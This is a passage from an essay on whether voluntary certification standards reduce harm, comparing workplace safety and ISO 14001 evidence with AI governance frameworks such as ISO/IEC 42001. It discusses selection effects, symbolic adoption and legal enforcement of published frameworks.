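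Certified workplaces were safer, partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate. This selection effect can make a useless certificate look good. In an invented example, certified factories have 36 injuries a year per 1,000 workers and other factories average 60, so the certificate seems to cut injuries by 40 per cent. But the certified factories had only 50 before they applied, which reduces the apparent effect to 28 per cent. Injuries also fell from 50 to 45 at similar factories that never applied, perhaps because of better machines. The fair comparison is between 36 and 45, a reduction of 20 per cent.

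Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent.

That is good evidence that a standard for processes can prevent harm, although matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. If a factory hires a new manager who cares about safety, the manager may both apply for the certificate and fix the machines, and some of the 20 per cent would then be due to the manager rather than the standard.

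The evidence on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is more mixed. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Their *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) studied over 3,000 major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The standard's monitoring and penalties are weak, as the title indicates, which makes the result more encouraging for AI standards.

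Other researchers have found no effect, or an effect only in some places. *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance* (Arimura, Darnall and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the standard's effectiveness varies by country and type of environmental impact, and that the usual statistical corrections for selection may not be enough. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) examines toxic releases from US makers of transport equipment. Its results suggest that certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but that small firms and off-site pollution may need regulation or other economic incentives.

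Selection can also work in the opposite direction. In an earlier version of their paper, Nemati and colleagues point out that heavy polluters may get certified to reduce public pressure and attract fewer inspections. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would then make certification look less effective than it is. An AI company might seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification right after a scandal for similar reasons.

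A selection effect matters less to a buyer than to a legislature. If careful companies are the ones that get certified, a buyer who picks a certified supplier gets a careful one, even if certification didn't make it careful. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore call the safety certificate a credible indicator of better average performance. But a legislature that gives certified companies a legal defence wants to change how companies behave, and it gains little if the certificate only identifies those that already behaved well.

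Studies of AI governance can also mistake correlation for causation. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite research in which organisations with a visible AI strategy were twice as likely to see revenue growth from AI as those with a more informal approach. A well-managed company is more likely both to have a strategy and to make money, so the strategy may have contributed nothing.

#### How far the comparison carries to AI

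The safety research refutes the argument that ISO/IEC 42001 can't prevent harm because it is a standard about paperwork, but it doesn't show that the standard will cut AI incidents by 20 per cent, or at all.

Factory managers know when a worker loses a finger, but an employer that uses applicant-ranking software may never learn that a qualified 54-year-old missed an interview because of it, so an internal audit has no accident to investigate. The rejected applicant is also a stranger to the company, not an employee like the injured worker.

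Pollution is a closer match in that respect because it mostly harms outsiders, but the results there are less consistent. Potoski and Prakash could also measure compliance against government limits on pollution, whereas AI often has no such limits. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own limits, so a company could improve its compliance by raising them.

Experience also matters, because the safety study covers two decades of certification, while AI audits are new. A factory's machines also change less between yearly visits than a developer's models do. The safety standard did not work everywhere. *Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'* (2020), a review of research on OHSAS 18001, found that success depends on certain conditions already being in place inside the organisation. Simons and Broniatowski similarly think NIST's framework is of little use to a company where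 nobody with authority listens to the people who run the system.

### Adoption in form only

Sociologists and management researchers call it *symbolic adoption* when a company takes on the visible parts of a practice without changing how it makes decisions. This need not involve dishonesty. Simons and Broniatowski observe that the easiest parts of a framework to adopt, such as meetings, dashboards and policies, are often the most visible, while the hard parts involve slowing a launch or taking power away from somebody. A busy company will do the easy parts first and may never get to the rest.

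The disclosure figures fit this description. Forty per cent of companies report oversight by a board or committee, but only 12.4 per cent report a policy on human oversight and 2.7 per cent a register of models. Even among the 836 companies that report an impact assessment, only 28.7 per cent report a human-oversight policy. Annual reports routinely mention boards but hardly ever mention registers of models, so some of the gap would exist even if every company had a register. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence that most of those boards oversee very little.

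In 2025, xAI dropped its draft thresholds after releasing a model that exceeded them. This is better evidence than a missing document because it involves a decision, and it shows that the thresholds did not constrain the company. But xAI is only one company, and OpenAI's pause is an example of the opposite. Neither case shows how common symbolic adoption is among the thousands of ordinary companies that use AI.

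Defenders of the frameworks reply that even adoption on paper is useful. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO concede that a commitment does not guarantee good governance, but argue that its absence weakens accountability and makes companies harder to compare. A company that adopts NIST's framework only to please a customer still has to name someone responsible for each system and record an error limit, which it might not otherwise do. A rejected applicant's lawyer may later be able to ask that person why the limit was 2 per cent.

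Because xAI had published its draft framework, Stelling and colleagues could show that the company had dropped its thresholds. In California, SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a framework that a company wrote mainly for show can become legally binding.

The reply is weaker where outsiders have no right to see the records. For example, the applicants on the Texas staffing agency's waiting list may never learn that the list existed. A company's lawyers may also advise staff to write policies so general that nobody could show the company had broken them.
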